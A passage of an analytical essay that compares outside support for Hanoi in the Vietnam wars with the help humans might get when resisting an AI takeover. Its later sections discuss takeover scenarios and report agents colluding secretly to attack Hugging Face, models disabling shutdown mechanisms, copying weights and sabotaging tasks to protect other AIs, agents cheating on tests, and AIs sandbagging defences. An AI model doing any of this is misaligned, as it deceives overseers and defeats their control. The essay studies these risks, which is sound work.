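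However, Lon Nol had closed the port six weeks before the Americans arrived, so the incursion helped keep it closed only if it saved his government. There is some evidence that it did. A communist lieutenant colonel who surrendered on 20 May said that his side had planned to take Phnom Penh by 3 May. One defector's account is weak evidence for such an ambitious timetable, but PAVN was certainly advancing and Lon Nol's army was in no state to stop it.

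Hanoi went back to the overland route and expanded the Trail to carry the extra load. It launched no major offensive near Saigon until April 1972, when PAVN divisions crossed from Cambodia and besieged An Loc, north of the capital. The incursion probably explains some of the delay, though Hanoi also had good reason to wait until more American troops had left.

### A deeper sanctuary and a wider war

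The communists lost a strip of camps along the border but gained much of eastern Cambodia. In a chapter of Tho's book, Lieutenant General Sak Sutsakhan, the last chief of Cambodia's general staff, complained that the allies pushed the communists inland instead of surrounding them. Allied bombing also emptied the border districts of civilians, and PAVN moved in. Sak thought permanently occupying the cleared areas would have helped both countries. Neither government had enough troops to do so, and Washington was unwilling to supply them.

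The allies helped complete the communist takeover of the far northeast when the South Vietnamese evacuated a Cambodian garrison from Ratanakiri province and left the area to PAVN. The evacuees numbered 7,000 soldiers and dependants, according to *Cambodian Incursion*.

In the United States, the incursion set off the largest student protests of the war. On 4 May National Guardsmen shot dead four students at Kent State University in Ohio. Senators John Sherman Cooper and Frank Church proposed an amendment to cut off money for American operations in Cambodia after 30 June. The Senate passed it on that date, but the House of Representatives rejected it. A narrower version, which barred American ground troops and advisers from Cambodia, became law the following winter. Neither this law nor the ban on ground troops in Laos stopped the bombing.

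After 1970, Hanoi's sanctuary in Cambodia was better protected in one respect, because the ban on American ground troops was now law. Under Sihanouk, its protection had depended on an American policy that a president could reverse at any time. But PAVN now had to guard longer supply lines and fight a Cambodian government that had previously helped it.

The Khmer Rouge benefited most, taking Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975. Well over a million people died under their rule. The journalist William Shawcross argued in his 1979 book *Sideshow* that American bombing and the incursion had spread the war and created the conditions for the Khmer Rouge victory. Kissinger blamed Hanoi, which had occupied Cambodian territory first and attacked Lon Nol's army before the Americans crossed the border.

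The dates support Kissinger's account of how the wider war began. PAVN was taking towns in April, and Sihanouk, by then in Beijing, had already called on Cambodians to fight the new government. Within a week of the coup, demonstrators in two eastern provinces had come out in support of him. Peasants who would never have joined a small communist party joined the Khmer Rouge because of his name.

Shawcross has a stronger case on what came afterwards. Sutsakhan, who was on the American side, says that PAVN's hold on the east gave it the time and the population to turn an invasion into a civil war between Cambodians. The allied attacks had helped drive PAVN there. American aircraft then bombed Cambodia until August 1973, much more heavily than in the secret raids. The two months of ground fighting probably contributed less to the Khmer Rouge's rise than the coup, PAVN's conquests or the later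 bombing, but no one can separate these causes cleanly, since each made the others worse.

Hanoi's alliance with the Khmer Rouge did not last long. William Le Gro's history *Vietnam* describes how, after the 1973 ceasefire, the Khmer Rouge banned the sale of Cambodian rice to Vietnamese communist units and tried to force them out of the border region. The Vietnamese communist headquarters, which Nixon had failed to find in 1970, ordered its troops to take rice from the Mekong Delta instead.

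## How much outside aid and sanctuary explain the outcome

Hanoi won its second war with arms from the Soviet Union and China and bases in Laos and Cambodia. The victory alone does not show how much the arms and bases contributed, because we cannot observe the same war without them. Several researchers have therefore compared many insurgencies, some with outside help and some without.

### What comparisons of many wars found

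*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki 2010), a RAND study for the US Marine Corps, sorted 89 insurgencies by outcome. It classed a sanctuary as voluntary if the host country let the rebels in, and involuntary if the host could not keep them out. The last column of the table covers only the wars that one side clearly won and gives the share won by the rebels.

| What the rebels had | Rebels won | Government won | Mixed or ongoing | Rebels' share |
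|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanctuary | 3 | 13 | 13 | 19% |
| Involuntary sanctuary | 3 | 3 | 8 | 50% |
| Voluntary sanctuary | 20 | 12 | 14 | 63% |
| No outside support | 1 | 12 | 9 | 8% |
| Support from non-state groups only | 4 | 5 | 6 | 44% |
| Support from a state, which ended | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20% |
| Support from a state, which lasted | 19 | 3 | 10 | 86% |

The widest gap in outcomes is between rebels who kept a state patron and rebels who lost one or never had one. Sanctuary seems to matter less, and Connable and Libicki suspect that sanctuary granted willingly is partly a sign that the host is also helping in other ways.

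A later RAND project covered 71 insurgencies that had ended by 2010. In *Paths to victory*, Paul explains that his team used data on nearly 300 factors for each war to test 24 ideas about how governments defeat rebels. In The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013), he reports that every winning government had reduced the rebels' "tangible support", their ability to replace fighters, weapons and money. Every winner also had adaptable forces and was clearly committed to the fight, and no losing government met all three conditions. RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010) describes an earlier study of 30 wars, in which tangible support predicted the winner better than popularity did when the two diverged.

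In *Transnational Rebels*, the political scientist Idean Salehyan analysed civil conflicts from 1951 to 1999 and found that they lasted longer when rebels had bases abroad. A foreign base shelters rebels from attack and makes it hard for the government to check what they are doing, so a peace agreement is harder to trust. But Connable and Libicki found that the government's chances improved slightly with time, so a base that keeps a movement alive may bring it no closer to victory.

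*External Support to Insurgencies* (Reider, 2014) reports that most scholars who have compared many insurgencies consider outside support critical. One exception is the Dupuy Institute's *Third-Party Insurgencies* (2016), which draws on 89 cases and concludes that outside support was not a primary driver of rebel success. This finding may be compatible with RAND's strongest result, because the Dupuy Institute asked whether the level of support mattered, while the RAND result concerns whether support lasted. Modest but steady aid that a movement cannot get elsewhere may help it more than a large amount of aid that it could replace.

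### Why the figures probably exaggerate

States choose which rebels to support, and they have little reason to spend money on a group that is about to be crushed. *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* examines both when states are willing to back rebels and when rebels are willing to accept. A table of outcomes would list the Viet Minh as rebels who had a patron and won, but they had already survived three years of war with France when China began to arm them in 1950.

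For governments the bias probably runs the other way, because foreign powers tend to step in when a government is in trouble. In Connable and Libicki's data, governments with outside backing won 6 of 15 decided wars, and those without it won 22 of 39. These figures do not show that the aid did harm, though Connable and Libicki argue that it nearly always makes a government dependent on its sponsor. Paul's team found that governments with foreign troops on their side won 14 of 28 wars, about as often as the rest.

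The gap between 86 and 20 percent has a similar problem. Some patrons leave because their client is losing, so defeat can cause withdrawal as well as result from it. A movement that wins quickly also gives its patron less time to leave.

Sanctuary and weak government tend to occur together, too. Salehyan (2010), in *Transnational Insurgencies and the Escalation of Regional Conflict*, describes "bad neighborhoods" where weak states border one another. A government that cannot police its frontier may be easy to beat even if the rebels have no sanctuary across it. South Vietnam was a fragile state next to two others, and no statistical method can fully separate its own weakness from that of Laos and Cambodia.

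Researchers also count support in different ways. In the RAND studies, tangible support includes recruits and money from the rebels' own country, so a government can cut it without acting against a foreign patron. Vietnam is especially hard to classify. If the Viet Cong were the insurgents, then Hanoi was their patron and North Vietnam their sanctuary, while China and the Soviet Union were patrons of Hanoi. If Hanoi was the insurgent, it was a very unusual one because it had a state, a conscript army and an air force.

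Small changes in coding can change the results substantially. The text of *How Insurgencies End* says that rebels without outside support won three times out of 18, but its table shows one win in 13 decided wars, about half the rate. Paul left 12 of the 71 wars out of the main analysis because the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided them, regardless of what the armies did. The Viet Minh's war against France could obviously be excluded for the same reason.

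### Cuba, Greece, Angola and Algeria

Fidel Castro's rebels took power in Cuba in January 1959 without the backing of a great power. Exiles and sympathisers sent money and some weapons, and the rebels had a sanctuary in the country's own mountains. But the United States had stopped sending arms to the dictator they fought, Fulgencio Batista, in 1958, and his officers were defecting. Che Guevara, one of Castro's commanders, concluded that guerrillas should not count on foreign sponsors, and died in Bolivia in 1967 trying to repeat the success. A movement can apparently win without a foreign patron if its enemy is collapsing, but France in 1946 and the United States in 1965 were not.

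The Greek communists fought their government from 1945 to 1949 with weapons, training and bases from Yugoslavia and, to a lesser extent, Albania. When the army drove them out of the mountains in 1948, they crossed the border, regrouped and came back. In July 1949 Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, closed the border, and the war was over by the end of the year.

Greece is better evidence than most such cases because Tito closed the Yugoslav border to the rebels in 1949 for a reason unrelated to the fighting. The Greek communists had kept their ties to Moscow after he quarrelled with it. But the rebels had also begun to hold ground like a regular army, with about 20,000 men against nearly 200,000. The government's forces had American aid and a capable new commander, and were already beating them that spring. Losing Yugoslavia probably hastened a defeat that was already likely.

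**Angola.** Jonas Savimbi's movement, UNITA, received money or arms from at least a dozen governments between the 1960s and the 1990s, but none fully committed to it. China gave Savimbi some training and a few weapons, then gradually stopped helping. UNITA's rival, the MPLA, had steady Soviet support. In 1975 it received tanks, rockets, aircraft and thousands of Cuban troops, and it took over the country. Savimbi kept fighting until he died in an ambush in 2002, by which time his income came largely from diamonds. Connable and Libicki think full Chinese backing in 1966 could have brought him to power, but this is a guess. The case does suggest that having many patrons helps little if none are reliable, and that a movement with its own money can keep fighting after their support ends.

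Sealing a border is the usual alternative to attacking the country behind it, and the political scientist Paul Staniland has argued that a good fence is often the better choice. France tried this in Algeria from 1957, with electrified fences that cut the rebels off from their bases in Tunisia and Morocco. The military analyst Jeffrey Record lists the Algerians among the insurgents who lost mainly because they could not get outside aid. That is a fair description of the fighting, but Algeria still became independent in 1962 because France decided it was not worth holding.

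A newer study, *The Fortification Dilemma*, adds that when a government closes the border, rebels get fewer supplies from abroad, so they depend more on local people and work harder to win them over. An earlier version, *Border Control and Insurgent Tactics*, says that they also turn from conventional to irregular attacks and harm fewer civilians. Closing the border may therefore leave a government with a weaker but more popular enemy.

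### Would Hanoi have lost without patrons?

Record calls the communist victory in South Vietnam a triumph of foreign help. Connable and Libicki, who quote him, think that without Chinese and Soviet aid Hanoi could at best have kept up a low-level insurgency. The historian William Duiker, quoted by Shao and Zhang, also finds it difficult to imagine Hanoi winning without its allies. He is less sure that the Viet Minh needed help to win the first war.

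Duiker's distinction seems right. The Viet Minh needed Chinese guns and shells to take Dien Bien Phu, but France might have given up without losing a major battle, as it later did in Algeria. If China had not backed the Viet Minh, the United States might also have paid less of France's war costs, and France might then have left sooner.

The second war started in much the same way. By early 1965 the Saigon government was close to collapse, which was a large part of why Johnson sent combat troops. China had been sending Hanoi rifles for years, but the communists came close to winning without missiles, tanks or a large flow of supplies.

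Once American troops arrived, Hanoi needed far more from its patrons. The bombing would have done more damage without Soviet missiles and imported food, though it is hard to say whether it would have broken Hanoi's will. The United States might have invaded North Vietnam if it had not feared China. Occupying the Red River Delta would have deprived the communist forces in the South of their headquarters, their reinforcements and the start of the Trail, and more rifles could not have made up for those losses.

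Hanoi also lost the option of going back to guerrilla war. The fighting of 1968 destroyed much of the Viet Cong's organisation in the South, and Record judges that the insurgency there was "effectively contained" by 1971. After that Hanoi depended on PAVN, which needed tanks, heavy guns and fuel. Record counts 560 tanks sent by China and at least 400 by the Soviet Union. If the aid had stopped in 1965, the Viet Cong might have fought on for years with what they had, but by 1970 a cutoff would probably have forced PAVN to give up its big offensives, with few guerrillas left to carry on the war.

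France and South Vietnam had a much richer patron and lost anyway, so supplies alone cannot explain the outcome. But South Vietnam lost only after the United States had pulled back and halved its funding between 1973 and 1974. By the end of 1974, a fifth of Saigon's air force was grounded for lack of fuel and spare parts, and infantrymen were down to 85 rounds a day. The Americans had trained South Vietnam's army to fight with plentiful supplies, so it suffered badly from a cut that might have hurt a more frugal army much less.

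The Strategist's article reports that in the 71 wars, no government defeated rebels who had a foreign country's regular troops on their side unless it had foreign troops on its side too. That fits 1975 well if PAVN counts as a foreign army in the South, because Saigon had been fighting without foreign troops since 1973.

Without Soviet and Chinese aid, Hanoi almost certainly could not have conquered the South in 1975. It might still have outlasted the Americans, who left partly because of the strain the war caused at home, but it would then have lacked the weapons to defeat the large South Vietnamese army.

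### Which kinds of help were necessary

Protected territory of some kind comes closest to being necessary for survival. It need not be abroad, since Castro had only the Cuban mountains and the Viet Minh held their own base areas before 1950. But the United States had aircraft and could land an army almost anywhere, so Hanoi probably did need a rear area that the Americans had decided not to invade. China's threat to intervene helped provide one. That threat may have been the most valuable thing any patron gave, but its effect is the hardest to measure because nobody knows what Johnson would have done if China had been neutral.

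The battles that ended each war required more heavy weapons, shells and fuel than Hanoi could make or capture. RAND's *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (2001) lists other kinds of help as the most useful: safe havens, money, political backing and direct military assistance. But that study covers wars after the Cold War, when rebels with money could buy rifles in many places, whereas Hanoi could not buy missile batteries on the open market.

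Foreign labour and advice seem to have been helpful but not necessary. PAVN kept growing after the Chinese engineers went home, and its Chinese advisers were sometimes badly wrong. Foreign training mattered more for complex weapons such as the SA-2, but Hanoi might have survived even with weaker air defences, since the ones it had never stopped the bombing.

It is fairly safe to say that lasting outside support improves a weaker side's chances, because most comparative studies agree and it is clear how such support helps. How much it improves them is far less certain. The true difference is probably smaller than the gap between 8 and 86 percent, but the studies do not show how much smaller.

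## Who could support humans resisting an AI takeover

The Soviet Union and China supplied Hanoi from outside the war, and the United States did not attack their factories and depots. A worldwide AI takeover might leave no such outside supplier. Once the takeover was complete, the AI would control every remaining army and factory, so a patron could help only while it was under way.

The possible helpers are states that the AI does not control, other AI systems, and AI that people run for themselves. To match Soviet and Chinese aid to North Vietnam, they would have to provide military equipment and supplies, expertise, manpower and a deterrent threat. Most writing on this is argument or fiction. The evidence, some experiments and one incident in July 2026, mainly concerns whether AI systems side with one another.

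### States that the AI does not control

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI that is better at research than any human. The AI is misaligned, but the company's leaders dismiss the warning signs, and the AI designs a successor loyal to itself. By 2028 the successor is advising the US government and helping to run an arms build-up. China's leading AI, which is also misaligned, agrees to work with it against the humans. In 2029 the two governments make peace and replace both systems with Consensus-1, an AI that the two systems designed together. Consensus-1 secretly serves its designers, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

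No state in this story could be a patron. AIs run the arms build-up in both of the strongest countries, and the rest of the world can only watch. Great-power rivalry brought Hanoi weapons, but here it helps the AIs, because the AIs in each country persuade their government that the other side is building terrifying new weapons.

The story shows how a takeover could leave humans without patrons, but it is not evidence that one would. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as something so detailed could be. He accepts that vaguer claims are more likely to come true.

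In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps. He guessed that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5.

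Together these would cut it eighteenfold. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would barely spread. A tenfold cut, the low end of Buterin's range, would not stop measles, and an AI might design something worse.

Buterin's defences depend on three conditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the hostile AI does not control them all.
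2. The hostile AI cannot hack every country's defences at once.
3. It does not control information so completely that nobody tries to prepare.

He did not expect a clean victory for humans, but he thought a high chance of even partial failure would deter a powerful AI from attacking. China's threat to intervene protected Hanoi in the same way, but an AI that hoped to control the whole world might weigh the risk differently. If success were worth a hundred times what it would lose by failing, it would gain on average by attacking whenever its chance of success was above one in a hundred. It might still wait for better odds, as Consensus-1 does in the story, so deterrence might only delay an attack.

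Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post with comments on the discussion site LessWrong, conceded that good defences could prevent a quick, total victory and that real events would probably be messier than his story. But a country that survived the first attack would have to win a war. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would face a huge force of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

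France might also be behind in technology. Kokotajlo feared that a lag of six months would be too long, while Tom Davidson replied that it would matter little because building things in the physical world takes years. How much the lag matters depends on how fast the AI's industry grows. In AI 2027, it doubles in a year or somewhat less. An equally large economy six months behind would have about 70 percent as much industry if industry doubled every year, but less than 2 percent if it doubled every month. France would have far less in either case, since its economy is less than a tenth the size of the American and Chinese economies combined.

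A state like France could in principle provide everything Hanoi got from its patrons, since it has arms factories, specialists, soldiers and nuclear weapons. The AI would need data centres and power stations, which the state could threaten with nuclear weapons, although in AI 2027 new interceptors weaken that threat. More importantly, unlike Hanoi's patrons, such a state would be fighting for its own survival. China could limit its part in the Vietnam war and keep its factories out of the fighting, but a country resisting a worldwide takeover would have no safe rear, so it would be an ally of other resisters rather than their patron.

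States might also support the AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the United States orders a misaligned AI to shut down. The AI has already smuggled copies of itself abroad, and it offers its services to governments that fear American domination. Washington threatens sanctions and sets aside 15 percent of American AI computing power for states that accept inspections. Over a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin to use the AI. Much like Hanoi, the AI is the weaker side and draws support from states that distrust its enemy.

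### Would one AI help humans against another?

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden thought that if there were several superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) and all were misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. GideonF was less sure. One AI might help humans defeat two others in return for, say, 80 percent of all future resources, instead of taking a third of them in an alliance of AIs. On those figures, siding with humans would get the AI more resources on average as long as it was at least 42 percent as likely to succeed as joining the alliance.

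Thane Ruthenis objected that humans could neither enforce such a deal nor check whether the AI meant to keep it. The AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. If they asked it for tools to verify its promises, it would supply tools with hidden flaws.

Davidson pointed out that the AIs would have trouble trusting one another too, just as revolutionaries often turn on each other after destroying the rule of law. Humans would already intend to uphold their legal institutions, and could use them to make promises to the AIs. Only one AI would need to change sides to expose the rest, and it might not ask for much, because some AIs might value their first resources far more than any they gained later.

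Finnveden favoured offering deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought it less than 50 percent likely that humans would make a credible offer of a large share, even if doing so would save humanity. The AIs might arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so they would not have to rely on promises. If they accused one another, humans might be unable to tell which was lying. Davidson accepted that very capable AIs would become good at making deals and that humans might not. He still thought some evidence would be clear enough for people to judge, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's computers.

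Davidson's case depends mainly on humans keeping their promises, while Ruthenis doubts that the AI would keep its own. That doubt is most serious when humans ally with an AI by giving it weapons or computing power and hope it behaves well after they win. It matters less if the AI first provides evidence against other AIs and humans reward it afterwards, because humans would have gained something even if the informer later proved hostile. The AI might still have informed only to get rid of its rivals. Such an informer would provide expertise, but no soldiers or deterrent.

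The Soviet Union and China competed for Hanoi's loyalty, but both wanted the United States to fail. Rival misaligned AIs would share no such enemy with humans, and each would itself be a threat to them. Humans would also have something to trade for an AI's help only while they still controlled data centres, power supplies and armies.

A patron can also make peace with its client's enemy, as China began to do in 1971. In the AI Futures Project scenario, an aligned AI called Elara-3 works with the US government. Two misaligned AIs estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, so they offer to leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 accepts and tells the White House, but most other governments never learn of the bargain. The Viet Minh also accepted less than they wanted at Geneva because their patrons preferred a settlement, but they could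 fight again five years later. In the scenario, however, a new AI enforces the division permanently.

This outcome depends on at least one company building an aligned AI that can keep up with the others. The scenario's main author is more optimistic about that than his colleagues. Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that making an AI safe would probably delay a company by more than three months, which might be too long.

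### How AI systems have treated one another so far

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a very hard hacking test and intended them to work separately. About 1,200 found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

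About 95 percent of these agents were copies of one unreleased research model, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). A researcher also told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases. The incident is therefore strong evidence that copies of a model can conspire without orders from a human, but weak evidence about alliances between different AIs.

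*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from several companies on tasks where obeying would shut down another AI. In one experiment, a fictional company told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server (Toback 2026, *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*). All eight models took steps to protect other AIs, although nobody had asked them to. These included making deliberate errors, disabling shutdown mechanisms and copying a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to another machine. The highest rates reached 99 percent, and models did more to protect an AI that had cooperated with them before.

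The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like "AI solidarity". An AI with a general aversion to harm might protect humans too. The fictional company was called OpenBrain, like the one in AI 2027, so some models may have recognised a familiar story and played the part they expected.

Some models expose wrongdoing. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, who gave coding agents a faulty automated test and told them not to exploit it. In one experiment, 94 percent of the agents that saw a colleague cheat successfully also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw a successful cheat. In networks of 256 agents, warnings from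 honest agents limited the spread of cheating.

*When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) mentions two earlier cases of reporting. Anthropic's Sonnet warned its user after detecting a planted instruction, which sometimes hurt its performance on its own task. Another agent found a secret channel and reported the agents using it, but its assignment was to spy on them.

The models differ enough that people could probably find some today that would report other models. Nobody knows whether this would hold for much more capable systems. Neither the Hugging Face incident nor the peer-preservation study tested Davidson's idea of paying an AI to inform on others.

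### AI that people run themselves

Buterin wants people to have AI on their own computers that is explicitly loyal to them. He argues that it would help them see through a far more intelligent AI's attempts at persuasion, even if it were somewhat weaker than that AI. He also argues that if everyone had AI that could find software flaws, developers could fix the flaws before attackers used them. This is partly why he thinks hostility to open-weight models has become riskier, and Kokotajlo agreed on that point.

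An open-weight model would be a little like the French rifles that the Viet Minh captured, because its maker could not take it back from a resistance movement. It could provide expertise and some materiel, such as software and designs, but no soldiers. It could deter an attack only if it made the defenders much harder to beat.

A resistance that relied on open-weight models would also have to keep up with the AI it was fighting. Companies keep some models private, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders may not know how far behind they are.

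Even a lag of a few months could become serious if AI research sped up. In the scenario AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027. At that pace, a model three months behind would be missing thirteen years of progress. A resistance would also depend on companies to keep releasing new models, since it could not afford to train its own. If they stopped, the resistance would be like an insurgency that had lost its state patron.

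The models also need chips and electricity. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory. Running it at a useful speed takes a server with around eight data-centre chips, which draws ten kilowatts or more. A diesel generator could power one such server, so a small group could run a capable model for as long as it had fuel and spare parts. But in AI 2027, OpenBrain has a fifth of the world's computing power and runs 300,000 copies of its AI at about fifty times human speed. A resistance could not come close to that, and it could not make its own chips, just as Hanoi could not make its own missiles.

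Owning the hardware would not make the AI loyal either. Kokotajlo pointed out that in his story nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Lifland replied that it might matter more whether people could tell if an AI was aligned. They could not find that out by running a model on their own computer. The open-weight models GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 were among the eight that protected other AIs in the peer-preservation study. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the misaligned AI makes its own weights public. It is confident that users cannot change its goals, and it can refuse to work or deliberately do badly when their aims conflict with its own.

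Abram Demski objected to Buterin that a hostile AI could also sabotage the defences it designed for humans. In AI 2027, all the advanced defences would come from AI, and the best AIs are allied. If a defence threatened the takeover, those AIs could fail to develop it or produce a poor version. Demski doubted that having hundreds of leading AI companies would solve this, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

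Kokotajlo argued that the AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and people would not agree that this proved bad intent. Davidson suggested that a company could check for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defences and having human experts draw up their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts had found, the company could treat that as a warning sign and train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could list the best ways to stop OpenAI from gathering unaccountable power today, but OpenAI might well be doing none of them, and complaints would not change that. Finnveden thought the check could have a substantial effect if the whole company insisted on it. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the company distrusted its AI, but he expected its leaders to trust it. Leaders who trust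 their AI are unlikely to insist on Davidson's check, even if the AI is holding back.

North Vietnamese crews could check that a Soviet missile worked by firing it at an aircraft, without having to trust the Soviets. Similarly, people can measure whether a filter cleans the air or a lamp kills microbes without trusting the AI that designed it. Complex software and new vaccines are much harder to check, so a hostile AI could sabotage them more easily. People can also install simple defences now, while no hostile AI is in a position to interfere.

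## Whether any place could be out of a hostile AI's reach

A sanctuary can be safe because the enemy cannot get in or find the people inside, or because the enemy has decided to stay out. Hanoi relied mainly on the second kind. American bombers could easily reach its camps in Laos and Cambodia, but ground troops seldom came, largely because presidents feared a wider war and anger at home and because, from 1970, Congress forbade an invasion.

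A hostile AI might have none of these reasons to hold back. People resisting it would then need places it could not reach or search, and the Vietnam wars provide little evidence about such places.

### What could restrain an AI

Law and public opinion restrained American presidents because Congress and voters could punish them. An AI that had already taken control would face no such punishment. Until then, it might have to be careful because people would still have power over it. In AI 2027, the AI could plausibly stage a coup in late 2027 but waits, because people could probably still switch it off. It works through officials who trust it, and even in 2030 its successor gets permission before building where people live.

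Fear of a wider war could last longer, if other states or rival AIs remained strong enough to do the attacker serious harm.

An AI might also depend on the people it meant to attack, whereas the United States never depended on the North Vietnamese. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things an advanced AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. People still run most of these. According to a RAND report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure an AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if the AI killed enough people.

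In AI 2027 this dependence does not last long. During 2028 human workers build the new factories, following instructions the AI sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. If output then doubled every year, they would make about 30 million more by mid-2030, when the AI kills nearly everyone. That is about 1 percent of today's human workforce, although an AI would not need much of the work people do, such as growing food. An AI might also get robots without building them. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots in ordinary use could be one software update away from serving a hostile AI.

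If a hostile AI depended on human labour, it would have a reason to spare workers at chip factories and power stations, but not a resistance hiding on a remote island. The workers could threaten to stop work, but only if they knew what they were building and could act together. The AI might also force them to continue.

An AI might leave some places alone because they were not worth the trouble of taking. That protection would shrink as its economy grew. If its factories covered 1 percent of the world's land and their area doubled every year, they would cover all of it in under seven years.

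### Refuges designed for other disasters

Researchers have studied how small groups might survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes building a refuge as a bet that the catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover in a way that people outside could not. One proposal he reviews would permanently house as few as 100 people, on the grounds that fewer than 100 founders first populated the Americas and Polynesia. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, add that a refuge must be isolated and self-sufficient.

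The most recent review, *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), drew on 152 documents about nuclear war, asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics, cyberattacks and other causes of widespread power failure. It found no place resilient to all the hazards it covered, which did not include a hostile AI. Australia did best, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation with other countries.

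That omission matters because these studies are mostly about outlasting a disaster. An island far from the fighting can escape the worst of a nuclear winter, and volcanic ash eventually settles, but an AI trying to kill everyone could search for survivors and wait for them to come out. Beckstead counts runaway AI among his "overkill" scenarios. He thinks refuges would be of limited use in these scenarios because such a powerful enemy could probably destroy any survivors, but he does not explain how.

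The table shows how this problem applies to several kinds of refuge. The supply figures for bunkers, shelters and submarines come from Beckstead, who took some of them from builders and the US Navy.

| Refuge | How long supplies last | Weakness against an enemy that searches |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss communal bunkers | 4.5 months | They are fixed and easy to locate |
| Private underground shelters | 6 months to 5 years, by one builder's account | Builders and owners keep records |
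| Nuclear submarines | More than 90 days | Crews must eventually fetch food |
| Largely uncontacted peoples, over 100 groups | Indefinitely | They have little resistance to common diseases and no modern weapons |
| Large islands such as Australia | Indefinitely for food, less for imported goods | Everyone knows where they are |

Submarines come closest to being out of an enemy's reach because they are so hard to find. Turchin and Green argue in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) that nuclear submarines could supply energy, oxygen and fresh water for years and withstand nearby nuclear explosions, though they are less sure about food. In AI 2027, drones kill the last survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. The story does not explain how a drone would find a submerged submarine, but the AI could instead watch the coasts until the crew ran out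 of food.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin accepts that his defences against disease would not stop killer drones the size of mosquitoes. But he thinks such drones could not win suddenly, and that people could defend themselves with similar technology. That might work for a city with factories and its own AI, but a hundred people in a bunker could hardly make the drones they would need.

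Living without computers would protect a community from hacking and online persuasion. It would not hide its fields, smoke or buildings from the air.

### Settlements in space

Buterin warned in 2023 that even Mars might not be safe from a hostile superintelligence. In his reply to AI 2027, however, he suggests that if people could upload their minds into robots, each person could keep a live backup on Mars in a different brand of robot. He labels this part of his argument science fiction.

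A settlement of ordinary humans would depend on Earth for a long time. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates that a settlement of 1,000 people, growing by 1 percent a year, would need about 1,800 tonnes of new equipment annually. If the residents made it themselves, the settlement would use an average of 19.5 megawatts of electricity. Launch opportunities to Mars come every 26 months, so missing one would leave 52 months between deliveries. Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in low gravity. Turyshev concludes that no one can yet say when a settlement could become independent.

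He also shows how delay reduces a settlement's benefit. In his example, Earth's population has a 1 percent chance of dying out over a century, and an independent settlement has a 90 percent chance of surviving that loss. A settlement that became independent after 30 years would reduce the risk of human extinction by 0.63 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for one that was independent from the start. If all the danger fell in the first 30 years, as it does in AI 2027, the slower settlement would not reduce the risk.

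Distance would probably help a hostile AI more than it would help settlers in space, because machines can cross space without air, food or a way home. A settlement would also rely on computers to keep people alive, and Turyshev notes that if it shared software with Earth, both could fail together.

### Could an AI find everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, set out with an engineer and a mathematician to test whether humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. He reports the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team examined three methods:

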